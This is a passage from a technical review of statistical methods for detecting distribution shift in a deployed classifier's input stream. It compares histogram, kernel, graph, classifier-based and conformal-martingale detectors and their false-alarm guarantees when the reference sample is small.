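| Seven real datasets | SPLL-CPM, slightly ahead of QT-EWMA-update | QT-EWMA |
| INSECTS | QT-EWMA-update | Scan-B, slightly ahead of QT-EWMA |

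The likelihood methods had an unfair advantage on the Gaussian streams because they assumed the correct distribution family. Scan-B had no such advantage, so its lead over QT-EWMA with 4,096 reference vectors is more informative. Frittoli and colleagues attribute that lead to the histogram's inability to detect changes inside a bin. The pattern was the same in the 2021 paper with a large reference sample, where QT-EWMA was the fastest detector in four dimensions but fell behind Scan-B and SPLL in 32. With 32 bins in 32 dimensions, the histogram makes only about one cut per dimension, and Frittoli and colleagues suggest adding bins as the dimension grows. An operator with 64 reference vectors can't do that, because 32 bins already leave only two vectors per bin.

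Frittoli and colleagues built SPLL-CPM as a baseline, but it is worth considering for operators with small reference samples. Once the reference sample has fixed the scoring formula, the scores of normal vectors are independent draws from a single distribution, so their ranks are distribution-free. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds conditional on the reference sample, however badly the mixture fits. A bad fit reduces power instead, and both QT-EWMA and QT-EWMA-update clearly beat SPLL-CPM on the INSECTS data.

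### How far the delays can be trusted

The delays can be compared with ARL0 because the run length is geometric. If a change doesn't affect the bins at all, QT-EWMA still raises an alarm after ARL0 further observations on average. A delay of 2,000 at an ARL0 of 2,000 therefore means that the change didn't make the alarm come any sooner.

In the stopping experiment, with 64 reference vectors in 16 dimensions, delays averaged roughly 600 to 1,200 observations. That is better than chance but slow for an sKL of 2. If the two directions of the divergence contribute equally, each is 1, and a standard approximation gives a delay of about log(2,000)/1, or eight observations, for a monitor that knew both P and Q.

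The tests at small N also don't show how well these methods would detect a change in the first 50 observations, which is the hardest case. The main experiments put the change at step 500, and the stopping experiment put it at step 250 or later. By then, QT-EWMA-update had processed several times as many new vectors as the 64 in its original reference, and SPLL-CPM had hundreds of normal scores for comparison.

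The number of bins and Scan-B's window size may have affected the ranking at small N. The paper compared bin numbers only with 512 or more reference vectors, so fewer than 32 bins might have worked better with 64 reference vectors. With 128 reference vectors, Scan-B had to use windows of 20 observations instead of its standard 100, which probably reduced its power.

Long delays are also hard to measure on streams of finite length. Suppose a detector's delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 5,000 observations, and the stream ends 9,500 observations after the change. About 15% of streams will end without an alarm, and leaving them out would reduce the measured average to about 3,300. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) addresses this by adapting the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that uses data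 from patients who leave a study before the event of interest. Streams without alarms are less of a problem in the run-length experiments, where streams were six times as long as the target ARL0. A detector that meets its target raises an alarm in 99.75% of them.

### Curved bins on a stream

KQT-EWMA, which Nogara Notarianni and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same moving average and thresholds to the bins of Kernel QuantTree. Only the shape of the bins differs, but each update takes more computation. The table adapts their comparison of computational requirements and adds rough operation counts for 16-dimensional vectors. The counts use 32 bins and four Gaussians for KQT-EWMA, one Gaussian and the latest 1,000 scores for SPLL-CPM, and the standard windows for Scan-B.

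| Method | Cost of building the description | Cost per new vector | Rough count |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT-EWMA | K·N·log N | K | 32 |
| KQT-EWMA, Euclidean distance | K·V·(N + N·d + d³) | K·d | 500 |
| KQT-EWMA, weighted Mahalanobis distance | K·V·(N + M·N·d² + d³) | K·M·d² | 33,000 |
| SPLL-CPM | m·N·d² | m·d + w·log w | 10,000 |
| Scan-B | None | n·B·d | 8,000 |

Here V is the number of candidate centres tried for each bin (250 in the experiments), M and m are the numbers of Gaussians, w is the number of stored scores, and Scan-B uses n reference windows of B observations each. Even the largest count is small for a modern computer unless vectors arrive very quickly.

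With 4,096 reference vectors, KQT-EWMA's delays on streams from a single Gaussian were less than half those of QT-EWMA, and the gap widened when the data came from two or three clusters. The weighted Mahalanobis version also halved the delay on the five real datasets with at most 28 dimensions, while keeping its average run length on target. On the INSECTS data, delays were similar to QT-EWMA's, and the weighted version had trouble meeting the higher run-length targets.

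Another comparison used four-dimensional Gaussian data and a target ARL0 of 1,000. KQT-EWMA detected changes sooner than SPLL and Scan-B. Both competitors had run lengths below the target, which should have made them quicker, so a looser threshold probably doesn't explain KQT-EWMA's lead.

False-alarm control failed when the reference was small for its dimension. In four dimensions, KQT-EWMA met its targets with 1,024 reference vectors but not with 128 or 256. With 4,096 vectors, it failed on the two real datasets with about 50 dimensions, and the plain Mahalanobis version also failed on 64-dimensional Gaussian data. Nogara Notarianni and colleagues attribute the failures to poor covariance estimates. This fits the earlier results for the batch version, whose thresholds assume the operator chose the distances without looking at the reference sample. The classifier, with 64 vectors in 16 dimensions,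 is well outside the range in which KQT-EWMA has worked.

QT-EWMA-update never rebuilds its bins, and the same rule could refine the expected shares of fixed, curved bins with very little computation. This would gradually correct errors in the shares caused by a small reference sample. Nogara Notarianni and colleagues reject an updating version of the curved-bin method as impractical because it would have to recompute the covariances and centres after every observation, but this rule would leave both fixed. It wouldn't fix the thresholds for the first few hundred observations, which would still depend on a Dirichlet distribution that the curved bins don't follow. To fix those, the operator would need separate data for choosing the centres and covariances.

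## Comparing samples directly: kernels, distances, graphs and classifiers

A detector that compares new vectors directly with stored reference vectors can detect changes within a histogram bin, which a histogram misses. But most of the resulting statistics are not distribution-free, so their thresholds are harder to set.

### Average similarity

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

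k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them:

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. To estimate it, the operator replaces each expected value with an average over pairs of observed vectors and leaves out the pairing of a vector with itself. Those self-pairs always have similarity 1, so including them would push the estimate above zero even when nothing has changed.

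Suppose the reference values are 0 and 2, the new values are 5 and 6, and σ = 1. The reference pair has similarity exp(−2) = 0.135 and the new pair has similarity exp(−0.5) = 0.607. The four pairs with one value from each sample are between 3 and 6 apart, and their average similarity is 0.003. The estimate is 0.135 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.003 = 0.736. If the new values were 1 and 3, the estimate would be 0.135 + 0.135 − 2 × 0.458 = −0.645. The true squared MMD can't be negative, but when it is zero, an unbiased estimate has to be negative some of the time.

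With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD can detect any difference between two distributions given enough data, but some other kernels miss certain differences. Wei and Xie (2022), in *Online Kernel CUSUM for Change-Point Detection*, point out that a polynomial kernel can't separate distributions whose moments agree up to its degree, so a kernel of degree 2 misses any change that preserves the means and covariances.

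The bandwidth σ sets the distance at which two vectors stop counting as similar. If σ is tiny, no two vectors count as similar and all three averages are close to zero. If it is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the two means divided by σ², so the test mostly detects changes in the mean. The usual compromise is the median distance between pairs of reference vectors, which is about 5.5 for 16 independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Wei and Xie tried 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the median on 20-dimensional Gaussian data whose standard deviation tripled, and found that both narrower and wider kernels delayed detection. As Song stresses, an operator who tries several bandwidths and keeps the most extreme result needs a threshold that accounts for the whole search.

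Energy distance avoids the bandwidth by averaging distances instead of similarities:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

For the old values 0 and 2 and the new values 5 and 6, it is 2 × 4.5 − 2 − 1 = 6. This looks like a different test, but Song sets out an identity that makes it a special case of the MMD. For any fixed point o, energy distance is exactly twice the squared MMD with the kernel

k(x, y) = (‖x − o‖ + ‖y − o‖ − ‖x − y‖)/2.

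With o = 0, this kernel gives the smaller of two positive numbers, so the squared MMD in the example is 0 + 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, half of 6. If both tests set their thresholds from the same shuffles, they raise the same alarms. Choosing a distance therefore means choosing a kernel, and the Euclidean distance gives the most weight to the coordinates with the largest spread.

A permutation test gives either statistic a valid threshold at N = 64. It is also much cheaper than it was for the fitted partitions. With 64 old and 32 new vectors, the operator computes a 96 × 96 table of similarities once, and each shuffle only changes which entries go into which average. (The bandwidth has to come from all 96 vectors, since a bandwidth based on the old ones alone would need recomputing in every shuffle.)

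If the classifier's 16 inputs were independent standard Gaussians and a shift with an sKL of 1 were spread evenly over their means, the squared MMD would be about 0.018. With no shift, the standard deviation of its estimate would be about 0.005. By a rough calculation, the test would detect this shift about 85% of the time at a 5% false positive rate.

### Scan-B

Shuffling the samples after every observation would be slow and wouldn't control the run length. *Scan B-Statistic for Kernel Change-Point Detection* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2015) presents an online detector that uses a formula to set the threshold instead. It is designed for operators with plenty of reference data.

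1. Draw n separate blocks of B vectors from the reference sample.
2. Treat the latest B observations as the test block.
3. Estimate the squared MMD between the test block and each reference block, and average the n results.
4. Divide the average by its standard deviation under no change, which the operator estimates in advance from the reference data.
5. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a fixed threshold b. Otherwise, wait for the next observation, drop the oldest one from the test block and repeat.

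The blocks can't overlap, so N must be at least nB. The formula that Li and colleagues give for the variance in step 4 simplifies to

2V(1 + 3/n)/(B(B − 1)),

where V depends on P and the kernel but not on n or B. Extra blocks therefore help only up to a point, because all of them face the same test block. With 5 blocks, the standard deviation is 26% above the value it would have with unlimited blocks, and with 15 it is 10% above. Wei and Xie's simulations agree, since results hardly changed beyond 15 blocks. For the classifier, 15 blocks would leave only four vectors in each.

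Li and colleagues derive the ARL0 as a function of b and B alone. It grows roughly as exp(b²/2), and for B = 20 and an ARL0 of 5,000 their formula gives b ≈ 3.36. The formula doesn't include P because they treat the standardized statistic as Gaussian. MMD estimates are skewed to the right, even with large blocks, so high values are more common than under a Gaussian. Li and colleagues found that the formula tends to set thresholds too low.

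They argue that a small error in b does little harm because the detection delay grows only in proportion to b. But the false alarm rate is very sensitive to such an error. By their formula, lowering b from 3.36 to 3.06 cuts the ARL0 from 5,000 to about 2,000.

Correcting for skewness makes the threshold much more accurate. Li and colleagues tested the correction on speech recordings with 3,000 reference samples, using an offline version of the test that scans a fixed sequence for a change. For windows of up to 50 observations, the uncorrected formula gave a threshold of 2.67 for a 5% false positive rate. The bootstrapped threshold was 2.96 even for a 10% rate, so the uncorrected test would have raised more than twice as many false alarms as intended. The corrected threshold for a 5% rate was 3.68, close to the bootstrapped 3.62. But the correction needs the statistic's third moment, which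 can't be estimated well from 64 vectors.

The published evidence for Scan-B's power is also somewhat weaker than it looks. In one offline test, the mean of each of 20 coordinates rose by 0.1 halfway through 200 observations. Scan-B detected this change 71% of the time, compared with 18% for Hotelling's T², the standard test for a change in a multivariate mean. However, Scan-B had separate reference blocks, while Hotelling's test had to estimate the old distribution from the 200 observations.

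In an online test, the kernel detector Scan-B took an average of 23 observations to detect a switch from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, counting only sequences in which it raised an alarm within 50 observations. Hotelling's test missed the switch. The result shows that a kernel detector can respond to a change in shape alone, but the average does not measure how often it does.

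### Searching over window lengths

Ten observations after a change, a window of 50 still contains 40 old vectors, which weaken the evidence of the change. Wei and Xie, whose paper was last revised in 2026, therefore compute the Scan-B statistic for every window length from 2 to w and take the largest. The window length that gives the clearest signal increases with the time since the change. The calculation for each length builds on the one before it, so the search requires no more computation, in order of magnitude, than a single Scan-B statistic with a window of w.

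The search requires a higher threshold. For w = 50 and an ARL0 of 5,000, Wei and Xie's formula gives roughly 4.4, compared with 3.2 for Scan-B with a single window of 50. With a skewness correction, the formula agreed fairly well with simulations on Gaussian data. The gap was larger for exponential and Laplace data, particularly at high ARL0 targets, and Wei and Xie recommend treating the result as a starting point for fine-tuning. An operator who doesn't know P can only fine-tune by resampling the reference data, which is unreliable when the sample is small.

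Wei and Xie set the thresholds in their experiments by simulating from the known distribution P. With 2,500 reference vectors, 30 blocks and w = 80, their detector had the shortest delays in various settings where the data before the change were 20-dimensional Gaussian. These comparisons are fair tests of detection speed, but they don't show that an operator could have reached the same ARL0 without knowing P.

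Their theory also explains how a small reference sample limits the method. By a rough calculation that ignores skewness, 15 blocks of 50 would detect the same Gaussian shift, with an sKL of 1, after about 28 observations, but they require 750 reference vectors. With only 64, the operator could use two blocks of 32. Even a window full of changed vectors would then raise the statistic to only about 3.4 on average, below the threshold of about 4.3, so an alarm would depend on a chance fluctuation.

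Having few blocks also makes the false alarm rate less predictable for any one operator. If the blocks stay fixed, a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the statistic's variance, where n is the number of blocks, comes from similarities among the reference vectors. This fraction is 6% with 15 blocks and 20% with two. For any one operator, these similarities add a constant offset to the statistic, which makes false alarms persistently more or less frequent than the formula predicts.

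In *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, Flynn and Yoo (2019) had already combined the MMD with CUSUM, again for settings with a lot of background data. They prove bounds on the time to a false alarm. Wei and Xie consider the bounds crude and note that the algorithm's faster MMD estimate has less power than the full one.

### Comparing the stream with its own past

*NEWMA* needs no reference sample. It converts each observation into random features, such as cosines of random projections, whose inner products approximate a kernel. It then keeps a fast and a slow exponentially weighted average of these features and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. The fast average gives more weight to recent observations, so it represents new data while the slow one represents old data. The detector therefore doesn't store any raw observations.

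The slow average eventually reflects the change too. If the fast average gives each new observation a weight of 0.05 and the slow one 0.01, the gap between them peaks at 54% of the size of the change after about 40 observations, and falls to 13% after 200. A gradual drift may never produce a large gap. An operator with 64 trusted vectors can feed them in first, but later observations soon outweigh them.

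False-alarm control is NEWMA's main weakness. Frittoli and colleagues state that an operator can set its ARL0 only when P is known. The NEWMA paper describes the classical methods for setting the threshold as generally unusable in practice, and instead uses one that is adjusted during monitoring. The adjusted threshold performed better than a fixed one in the paper's experiments, but it doesn't guarantee a chosen ARL0.

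*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* replaces the two fixed rates of forgetting with one that adapts. When a new observation doesn't fit the recent past, the detector discounts old data faster. It monitors the squared length of the averaged feature vector. With a Gaussian kernel, shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape leaves the long-run length unchanged. While the average contains a share w of new data, the squared length dips by w(1 − w)MMD², which is at most MMD²/4, and then recovers. The method can therefore detect such a shift only during the transition. Its theoretical threshold assumes that the rates of forgetting follow a fixed schedule, but the method's rates depend on the data.

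### Counting neighbours

Graph tests depend only on which vectors are close together. The operator pools the old and new vectors, draws an edge from each one to its k nearest neighbours, and counts the edges that join an old vector to a new one. If the two samples come from different distributions, vectors tend to have neighbours from their own sample, and the count is low. With 64 old vectors, 32 new ones and k = 5, the graph has 480 edges, of which about 216 should join old to new if the distribution hasn't changed.

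The graph doesn't depend on which vectors are old, so a permutation test can keep it fixed and shuffle only the labels.

In high dimensions, a detector based on the simple count can respond more slowly to a larger shift. Chu and Chen (2018), in *Sequential Change-point Detection for High-dimensional and non-Euclidean Data*, simulated 100-dimensional Gaussian vectors whose mean moved by a distance of 2.5. When the standard deviation also fell from 1 to 0.75, which put the two distributions further apart, an existing count-based detector took longer to raise an alarm than when only the mean moved.

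The result follows from the average squared distances, which are 200 between two old vectors, 162.5 between an old and a new one, and 112.5 between two new ones. Most old vectors therefore have new vectors as their nearest neighbours, which keeps the number of old-new edges high.

Chu and Chen instead count the edges within the old sample and within the new sample separately. A weighted sum of the two counts responds mainly to a change in location, and their difference responds mainly to a change in spread. One of their statistics standardizes these two quantities and adds their squares, and another takes the larger. Both detected the combined change faster than the mean shift alone.

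Chu and Chen's online detector builds the graph from the latest 200 observations, tests a range of possible change points in that window and takes the largest result. As with Scan-B, a formula gives the threshold for a chosen ARL0. They checked the formula against 10,000 simulations with a target ARL0 of 10,000 observations.

For the sum of squares, the formula could be badly wrong when the search allowed short segments. In 1,000 dimensions, with one neighbour per vector and segments as short as 25 observations, it gave a threshold of 23.9, but the threshold needed in simulations was 29.3. Using the lower threshold would make the run length several times shorter than intended. With a minimum of 40 observations, the formula gave 23.1 and the simulations gave 22.9.

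A skewness correction brought the thresholds for the other statistics to within about 0.1 of the simulated ones, even with segments of 25, but at that level an error of 0.1 still changes the run length by about a third. All these checks used Gaussian data.

A window of 200 is also more than three times the size of the classifier's reference sample of 64 vectors. New data will eventually fill the window, but the original vectors then drop out. Once the window holds only observations from after a change, the detector has no pre-change data to compare them with.

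*Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* keeps the reference sample and avoids rebuilding a graph for every observation. The method splits the reference vectors into two groups and scores each vector in one group by its total distance to its nearest neighbours in the other. It scores each new vector the same way, and the vector's p-value, p, is the share of reference scores at least as high. The detector then accumulates log(α/p) with the CUSUM rule, so only persistent outliers raise an alarm.

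Splitting 64 vectors in half leaves 32 scores. If the smallest possible p-value is 1/33 and α is 0.05, no observation can contribute more than log(33 × 0.05) = 0.5. The method also can't respond to new vectors that are unusually close to the old ones, because only large distances count as evidence.

### Training a model to tell old from new

A classifier two-sample test trains a discriminator, a model separate from the deployed classifier, to predict whether a vector is old or new. If nothing has changed, old and new vectors come from the same distribution, so the discriminator should do no better than chance on vectors it hasn't seen. Better-than-chance performance is evidence of a shift.

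The test vectors must be separate from the training vectors because a discriminator can fit noise. For example, a discriminator could assign each vector to the nearer of the two sample means. Trained on 64 old and 32 new vectors in 16 dimensions, it would classify about two thirds of its training vectors correctly even if the distribution hadn't changed. Unequal sample sizes can also inflate accuracy, since always answering "old" would be right two thirds of the time here. Averaging the accuracy on old vectors with the accuracy on new ones corrects for this.

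If the operator trains a discriminator on half of each sample and tests it on the rest, each half has 32 old and 16 new vectors. For the Gaussian shift with an sKL of 1, the best possible discriminator would have an accuracy of 69%, but one trained on so few vectors would reach about 62%. To conclude at the 5% level that it beats chance, the operator needs an accuracy of about 63% on the held-out vectors, so the test would detect the shift only about half the time. The permutation test with the MMD, which uses all 96 vectors, detected it about 85% of the time.

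Accuracy also ignores the confidence of each prediction. Comparing the discriminator's scores on the held-out old and new vectors raises the power to roughly 65%. The operator can avoid holding out any data by retraining the discriminator in every shuffle of a permutation test. That is easy for a simple linear model, but a neural network might need more than 150 training runs per batch.

Learned kernels involve the same choice. If a network adjusts the kernel to separate old from new vectors, the test's threshold must come from data the network didn't train on or from retraining the network on each shuffle. Frittoli and colleagues describe NTK-MMD, which trains several networks on different splits of the reference data and bootstraps thresholds from the held-out parts. They note that this does not control the average time before a false alarm (ARL0).

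Training a model to compare samples can be worthwhile when no standard distance captures the relevant change, but the evidence that this works with small samples is weak. In Wei and Xie's simulations, detectors based on neural networks found changes more consistently than any other kind, though they were hard to tune to be as fast as the kernel methods. The neural detectors' performance fell quickly on real problems with limited data. Song warns that fitting on short segments can hide weak effects or exaggerate the separation between samples.

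### What each method requires

In the table, n is the number of reference blocks, B or w is the window length, and m is the number of random features.

| Detector | Reference data | Memory | Work per new observation | False-alarm control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD or graph test on batches, with shuffling | No fixed minimum | N + ν vectors | About N + ν similarities or distances, plus the shuffles for each batch | Valid at any N, on average over reference samples |
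| Scan-B | At least nB vectors (100 for 5 blocks of 20) | (n + 1)B vectors | About nB similarities | Formula for ARL0, with thresholds that tend to be too low |
| Online kernel CUSUM | At least nw vectors (750 for 15 blocks of 50) | (n + 1)w vectors, plus similarities on the order of nw² | About nw new similarities, then sums over the stored ones | Formula for ARL0, less accurate for non-Gaussian data |
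| NEWMA | None | Two averages of m features | m features | ARL0 only if P is known |
| Chu and Chen's graph detector | A window of about 200 observations | 200 vectors | 200 distances, a graph update and a search over change points | Formula for ARL0, accurate only if segments aren't too short |
| Held-out discriminator on batches | Enough to train and test | The samples and the model | Little until the batch is full, then one training run | Valid at any N if the held-out vectors are exchangeable |

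Frittoli and colleagues call the need for a large amount of reference data a major limitation of methods based on the MMD. This limitation applies to the online versions, whose blocks and formulas both depend on that data, but not to the batch test, which uses shuffling instead of a formula and would save almost no computation by using blocks at N = 64. The batch test's main drawback for the classifier's operator is the wait for each batch to fill.

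## Evidence that can be checked at any time: conformal martingales and e-detectors

The permutation test controls false alarms for one batch. If the operator repeats it after every new vector and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the test will eventually raise a false alarm. Methods based on betting avoid this by keeping a running measure of evidence with a guarantee that covers the whole monitoring period.

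### Testing by betting

A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each new observation before seeing it. The odds are fair if the distribution hasn't changed, and she never stakes more than she has. Without a change, no strategy can raise her average wealth above one dollar. If she gets rich anyway, that suggests the distribution has changed. Statisticians call her wealth a test martingale.

If no change occurs, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose she quits as soon as she has 20 dollars. Her average final wealth is still at most one dollar. If she reached 20 dollars in more than 5% of streams, those streams alone would push the average above 20 × 0.05 = 1 dollar. An operator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

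A bound on ARL0 is much weaker than the 5% lifetime guarantee, since it still allows a false alarm in every stream. Under the lifetime guarantee, at least 95% of unchanged streams never produce a false alarm, so the ARL0 is infinite, as Song points out.

The natural logarithm of wealth, in units called nats, is a convenient measure of evidence. A wealth of 20 is 3.0 nats, and a wealth of 1,000 is 6.9.

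### From ranks to wealth

To set fair odds, the operator must know how the quantity the gambler bets on is distributed when nothing has changed. For raw vectors, that means knowing P. In a conformal test martingale, the gambler bets on ranks instead, because their distribution doesn't depend on P. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) traces the first attempt to detect changes this way to work by Ho in 2005.

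For each new vector, the detector does the following.

1. Compute a score that measures how unusual the vector is, such as its distance from the average of the model's training data.
2. Count how many earlier scores are higher, including those of the reference sample.
3. Compute p = (number higher + u × number tied)/n, where n is the number of scores so far. The new score counts as tied with itself, and u is a random number between 0 and 1.
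4. Multiply the wealth by b(p), where b is a betting function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting function b(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). Setting ε = −1 bets on small p-values, which come from unusually high scores. Suppose the classifier's operator uses this bet with 64 reference scores.

| New vector | Earlier scores that are higher | u | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
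|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 64 | 0.4 | 3.4/65 = 0.052 | 1.448 | 1.45 |
| Second | 10 of 65 | 0.7 | 10.7/66 = 0.162 | 1.338 | 1.94 |
| Third | 40 of 66 | 0.2 | 40.2/67 = 0.600 | 0.900 | 1.74 |

The first two vectors have high scores, so the gambler wins money on both. The third is ordinary, and she loses a tenth of her money. Her wealth can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per vector, so she needs at least eight vectors to reach 20.

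The operator usually doesn't know whether a change will raise or lower the scores. Prinster and colleagues therefore divide the money among bets with ε = −1, 0 and 1, and move some of it between them as monitoring continues. The total is still a fair wealth process, because splitting money among fair bets can't create an advantage.

### What the guarantee requires

If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Every order of the data is equally likely, so the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, and the earlier ranks give no information about it. This holds exactly with 64 reference vectors and does not require knowing P.

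The score must not treat the newest vector differently from the earlier ones. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an extreme example of a score that does, which is 0 for any value that has already appeared and 1 otherwise. With continuous data, the newest vector always gets the top rank, and the gambler's wealth keeps growing although nothing has changed. Fitting a Mahalanobis distance to the 64 reference vectors causes a milder version of this problem, as it did for Kernel QuantTree.

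The lifetime guarantee is also marginal, so it limits the false-alarm probability only on average over reference samples. With an average of 5%, up to one reference sample in ten can have a false-alarm probability of 50% or more. An unrepresentative reference sample makes normal data look shifted, although this bias fades as normal vectors join the comparison set.

### A new gambler at every observation

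A gambler who starts betting on the first day may be nearly broke when a change comes. With ε fixed at −1, the bet loses an average of 0.045 nats per observation when nothing has changed, so after 1,000 such observations her wealth is typically around e^−45. Even if every later p-value were close to zero, she would need about 120 more observations to reach 20 dollars. Keeping some money in the neutral bet, ε = 0, reduces this loss.

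Shin and colleagues solve the problem with an e-detector, which in effect sends in a new gambler with one dollar at every observation and adds up everyone's wealth. A gambler who starts just after the change has no losses to recover. If all the gamblers use the same bets, the total M_n follows a simple rule known as the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion:

M_n = b(p_n)(M_{n−1} + 1), with M₀ = 0.

The three multipliers in the table give totals of 1.45, 3.27 and 3.85.

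The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. By then, the gamblers have brought in one dollar per observation. Fair bets can't increase that money on average, so the average total at a false alarm is at most the average number of observations before it, which is ARL0. The total at the alarm is at least 1/α, so ARL0 is too. Setting the threshold at 1,000 guarantees an ARL0 of at least 1,000 without any simulation.

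Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that summing restarted wealth also limits early false alarms. At this threshold, the probability of a false alarm within the first m observations is at most m/1,000. For the first 100 observations, this bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% probability for a monitor with a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm at each observation.

A CUSUM version tracks the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total wealth of all the gamblers. With the same threshold, it never raises an alarm sooner than the total does. Shin and colleagues recommend using the total when the operator cannot calculate a lower threshold for the CUSUM version.

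### What the operator must know about normal data

An e-detector can use any bets that are fair, or unfavourable to the gambler, under every distribution that the operator counts as normal, so the bets don't have to be based on ranks. The more the operator can say about normal data, the more bets qualify.

| What the operator knows | Basis of the bets | What the detector can find |
|---|---|---|
| P and the particular Q to look for | Ratio of the two densities | That change and similar ones |
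| Limits on a value and a ceiling on its normal mean | How far the value exceeds the ceiling | A rise in the mean |
| That two parallel streams normally have the same distribution | Differences between the streams | A difference between them |
| That normal data are exchangeable | Ranks of a score | Changes in the distribution of the score |

Shin and colleagues applied the second approach to eight seasons of games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed that no game was won or lost by more than 80 points and that the team's average point difference was normally at most −1. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. They didn't need a reference sample or a model of the scores, and they didn't have to assume that every game had the same distribution.

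But if an operator estimates the ceiling from 64 reference values, the estimate has a standard error of 0.125 standard deviations. If the ceiling is below the true mean, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. Adding a safety margin of 0.21 standard deviations would reduce the chance of this to about 5%, but the detector then could not detect many smaller shifts.

### Late changes under a lifetime guarantee

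If every new gambler starts with a full dollar, the lifetime guarantee no longer holds, because the total stake grows without limit. Shin and colleagues note that the guarantee returns if the initial stakes add up to at most one dollar, which means later gamblers must start with very little.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas suggest giving the kth gambler

w_k = 1/log(e + k − 1) − 1/log(e + k).

These stakes add up to one dollar. The 1,000th gambler gets about 0.00002 dollars and must gain 13.8 nats to reach 20 dollars, the alarm threshold that limits the lifetime probability of a false alarm to 5%. In an e-detector with an ARL0 of 1,000, any gambler who gains 6.9 nats triggers an alarm.

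They prove that when a change comes after T observations, the delay is about log T/KL(Q, P) for large T, and that no detector with a lifetime guarantee can improve on this to first order. For a Gaussian shift of half a standard deviation at T = 1,000, the formula gives a delay of 55 observations. This is optimistic for this T, since gaining 13.8 nats at the same rate would take 110 observations.

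The method behind the theorem is also less practical than the theorem suggests. It fits a histogram to recent ranks to learn which ones have become more common, then reorders the ranks so that its bets favour those. But the published rule for choosing the number of bins gives a single bin until the stream has more than 10^111 observations. With one bin, the histogram can't show which ranks have become more common, so the bets win only when scores rise.

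### How much evidence a small reference sample can support

A small reference sample limits any wealth process that must be fair for every P. Suppose the N reference vectors come from P and all the new vectors come from Q. Let W be the gambler's wealth after any number of new vectors.

The gambler's odds must also be fair if the normal distribution happens to be Q. If the reference vectors had come from Q too, nothing would have changed, and the average of W would be at most 1. The two situations differ only in the reference vectors, so their likelihood ratio is

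R = p(x₁)/q(x₁) × … × p(x_N)/q(x_N).

Dividing by R converts an average over the real data into an average over data drawn entirely from Q. The average of W/R over the real data is therefore at most 1. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the average of log W − log R is at most log 1 = 0. This gives

E[log W] ≤ E[log R] = N · KL(P, Q).

The number of new vectors doesn't appear in the limit, so monitoring for longer can't raise it.

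For a Gaussian shift of half a standard deviation, KL(P, Q) is 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. The average evidence can't exceed 2.5 nats with 20 reference values or 8 nats with 64. Reaching a wealth of 1,000 requires 6.9 nats.

A reference sample of 64 values is therefore barely enough, and it also makes detection slow. Comparing the data with an unchanged Gaussian stream whose mean lies between the old and new means gives a tighter limit on the average evidence. After N reference values and M changed values, that limit is 0.125 × NM/(N + M) nats. With 64 reference values, the average evidence can't reach 6.9 nats before 405 changed values have arrived, whereas with 256 it could take as few as 71.

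| Reference size N | Limit after 64 changed values | Limit after 256 changed values | Limit with unlimited changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 nats | 2.3 nats | 2.5 nats |
| 64 | 4.0 nats | 6.4 nats | 8.0 nats |
| 128 | 5.3 nats | 10.7 nats | 16.0 nats |
| 256 | 6.4 nats | 16.0 nats | 32.0 nats |

These are limits on averages, and a particular stream can exceed them. A gambler who knew P and Q could stake everything on an event with probability 1 in 1,000 under Q. By the same argument as the power ceiling for fixed tests, she would reach 1,000 dollars in at most 20% of streams with 20 reference values and 82% with 64. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a general version of this result. Suppose the number of observations before the change is fixed and a detector has a lifetime guarantee for every distribution. The detector can't be certain to find the change, however long it runs, unless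 Q can produce values that are impossible under P.

N includes every normal vector the detector keeps for comparison, so the limit rises as monitoring continues without a shift. The limit is most restrictive for shifts that occur soon after deployment.

Reducing each vector to a score can lower the limit much further. For the 16-dimensional Gaussian shift with an sKL of 1, KL(P, Q) is 0.5, and 64 reference vectors allow up to 32 nats. If the score is the distance from the old mean, its distribution hardly changes, and the limit is about 1 nat. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that a score preserves all the evidence only if it determines the likelihood ratio between Q and P, and the operator doesn't know that ratio.

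### Simulations with a change after 250 to 2,000 observations

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas tested a simpler version of their method on Gaussian data whose mean rose by 1.2 standard deviations. They used the fixed betting function 0.15p^−0.85, a lifetime false-alarm limit of 5% and 50 streams for each change time T. They monitored each stream for 5T observations after the change.

| Observations before the change | Changes detected | Median delay |
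|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | No alarm in most streams |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 |

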